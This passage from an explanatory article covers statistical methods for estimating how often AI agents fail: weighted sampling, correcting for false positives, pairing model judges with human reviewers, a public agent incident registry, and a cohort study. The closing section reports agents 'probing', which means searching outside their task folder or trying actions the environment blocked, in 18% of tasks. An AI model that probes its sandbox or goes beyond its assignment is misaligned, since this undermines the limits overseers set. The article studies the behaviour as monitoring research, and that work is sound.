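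The method assumes that a given score corresponds to the same prevalence in every version. In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out items with high scores for two content categories. Direct labelling found that prevalence fell by 0.70 and 0.31 percentage points, while the reused calibration gave 1.03 and 0.49. Chance could explain either difference, but both reused-calibration estimates were about 50% higher than the direct ones. A company that reused a calibration to compare two versions of an agent would also need to label some outputs directly from time to time.

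These systems show that risk-based sampling with known probabilities works for online content. The same formula would apply to agent transcripts, but Pinterest's results do not show how well a risk score would find agent failures.

### When false positives outnumber failures

Weighting corrects for the sampling but not for wrong labels. If the true prevalence is θ, and the labeller detects a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, the measured prevalence is

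rθ + f(1 − θ)

With θ = 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, this gives 0.19%, almost twice the true value, and about half of the items labelled as violations are not violations. Missed violations have a much smaller effect because they can lower the estimate by at most a fraction 1 − r, which is 10% here.

If r and f are known, subtracting f from the measured prevalence and dividing by r − f recovers θ. But a small f is hard to measure. If human reviewers check 10,000 innocent items and find that the labeller wrongly flagged 10, the 95% interval for f is about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.16%. The Melbourne antibody survey had the same difficulty with its test's specificity. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

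Error rates from a special test set can also be misleading. On Pinterest's expert-labelled set for one policy, the best model's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points below a single human reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. If that rate applied to all content, false positives would outnumber real violations by at least 27 to 1 at a prevalence of 0.1%. The test set probably contains many borderline items, so Dobi and colleagues estimate error rates from a random part of the daily sample.

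### Dividing the work between model judges and human reviewers

In the log of a million transcripts, a model judge that flags 90% of failures (r) and 0.1% of successes (f) would flag 450 of the 500 failures and about 1,000 successes. Human reviewers could correct the resulting estimate by checking some of the judge's verdicts.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats this as a two-phase design. The judge rates every output, and people rate a subsample drawn with known probabilities. A model then predicts the human ratings from the judge's ratings. The estimate is the average prediction across all outputs plus the weighted average difference between actual and predicted human ratings in the subsample. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

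The number of human reviews depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. If the judge rates N outputs and people rate a random fraction π of them, the estimate is as precise as one from n* human ratings alone when

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − π)(1 − R²)/π]

If R² is 0.7 and the target is n* = 200, then 2,000 judge ratings reduce the number of human reviews to 65. More judge ratings cannot reduce that number below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. Assigning more human reviews to the types of output where the judge is less reliable saves about another 2% to 13% in Kim's examples. All these figures were calculated rather than measured in a field trial.

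Savings this large are unlikely when failures are rare. The judge in the example has an R² of 0.82 on a dataset with equal numbers of failures and successes, but only 0.28 on the log. Someone who measured R² on the enriched data would conclude that people need to do as few as 18% of the reviews, when the true minimum for random sampling is 72%.

How the company divides its human reviews then matters a great deal. With 2,000 reviews, the standard error of the estimated number of failures in the log would be:

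| Method | Flagged transcripts reviewed | Unflagged transcripts reviewed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the judge | 3 | 1,997 | 500 |
| Random sample, using the judge's verdicts as predictions | 3 | 1,997 | 720 |
| Random sample, using the failure rate for each verdict as the prediction | 3 | 1,997 | 420 |
| All flagged transcripts, the rest at random | 1,450 | 550 | 300 |
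| Optimal allocation, as in the Wilms tumour study | 173 | 1,827 | 170 |

Using the judge's verdicts directly is worse than ignoring the judge, because most of its positive verdicts are wrong. Even with the optimal allocation, the estimate depends heavily on whether the reviewed sample includes any of the 50 failures the judge missed, and the standard error doesn't show this. There is a 91% chance that the 1,827 unflagged transcripts in the sample include none of them, which gives an estimate of about 450. If they include one, it counts as 547 failures, and the estimate rises to about 1,000. If the judge gave graded scores instead of verdicts, reviewers could use them to focus on the riskiest unflagged transcripts.

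*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents OPAL, a method that uses graded scores to choose each item's probability of getting an expert label. OPAL minimises the variance of the researcher's estimate, which can be an odds ratio. Noisy scores could produce extreme weights, so OPAL makes the probability a smooth function of the model's uncertainty.

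One test of OPAL used chest X-rays from 19,596 patients to estimate the odds ratio for an enlarged heart between patients under 40 and older ones. Only 21% of the patients were under 40, and a smaller share of them had the condition. If the predictions for a younger and an older patient were equally uncertain, the optimal rule would make the younger one about seven times as likely to get an expert label. OPAL's estimates were about as precise as estimates made without predictions from nearly three times as many expert labels on randomly chosen patients. But a third of all the patients had an enlarged heart, so the test does not show that OPAL would reduce labeling as much when failures are rare.

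Simpler designs can capture much of the benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, replayed human evaluations of language models, revealing only the labels each method requested. Their baseline divides outputs into ten groups by automatic score, samples each group in proportion to its size, and combines the groups' average human labels. On human preference data, omitting the score groups raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%. When the groups were used, the best possible linear correction using the scores reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%.

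Unequal allocation was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, its effect on the error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores implied that nearly all the answers in the top group were good, so the rule reduced that group's labels from 25 to 5, but only 77% of the answers were good. One adaptive method, which uses early labels to choose which items to sample next, had a lower error than the simple baseline for only 4 of the 19 systems. Some adaptive designs also produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value as little as 75% of the time.

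Ma and Candès did not compare OPAL with this kind of baseline, so OPAL's advantage over one might be smaller. But the success of proportional sampling does not extend to very rare failures. In the log, sampling flagged and unflagged transcripts in proportion to their numbers gives a standard error of about 420, compared with 170 for the optimal allocation.

### Incident reports without a denominator

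Public incident reports supply cases but not the population they came from. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public from 2022 to 2026 in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They state that their counts do not estimate how often agents fail, because the registry contains only what people chose to publish and nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

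Even percentages within the registry depend on how events came to light. A generative AI agent acted in 336 records, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%. Across the whole registry, harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations.

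This mixture can make harm appear to depend on autonomy. Among the 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But many of the assistant records describe vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed before anyone was harmed. When Kumar and colleagues used the whole registry and gave each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Some of the groups used to calculate these figures contain only one or two records, so the figures cannot show that autonomy has no effect.

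The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, while all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, an agent security test, involve an attacker's instructions.

### A cohort of agents

Jiang and Colditz (*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, 2026) started with a defined population instead. They gave 200 agents, built on nine language models, the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a controlled computer environment and recorded every action. The agents completed all 3,600 tasks, so the study has a denominator for calculating failure rates.

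The exposure was "curiosity", which meant opening a file in the task folder that the agent did not need. The outcome was "probing", which meant going beyond the assignment, for example by searching outside the folder or trying something that the environment blocked. Agents probed in 641 tasks (18%), and 72 of the 200 agents did so at least once, which are rates that one cannot calculate from an incident registry.

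The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high (interval 1.08 to 3.55) when the agent had been curious earlier in the same task as when it had never been curious. The estimate adjusts for the language model, the task and the agent's progress. Jiang and Colditz calculate that preventing curiosity could prevent 25% of probing (interval 5% to 38%) if the association is causal.

That is a large assumption, because both behaviours involve looking at things the task does not require, and an unmeasured cause, such as confusion about the instructions, could produce both. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the rest, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. The steady rate of probing does not rule out a causal effect, because with an odds ratio of about 2, that fall in curiosity would reduce probing by only about 10% in relative terms. The study also took place in an artificial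 environment, and Jiang and Colditz warn that agents in ordinary use may behave differently.

Probing was common enough to study without enrichment. At the log's failure rate of 0.05%, 3,600 tasks would contain about two failures. A company with a million recorded tasks could treat them as a cohort and compare each failure with a few agents that had reached the same point in the same task without failing. With this nested case-control design, reviewers would not have to read every transcript. The agent study did not test the design, so the support for using it on agents comes from the theory and from results in human cohorts such as the smelter workers.
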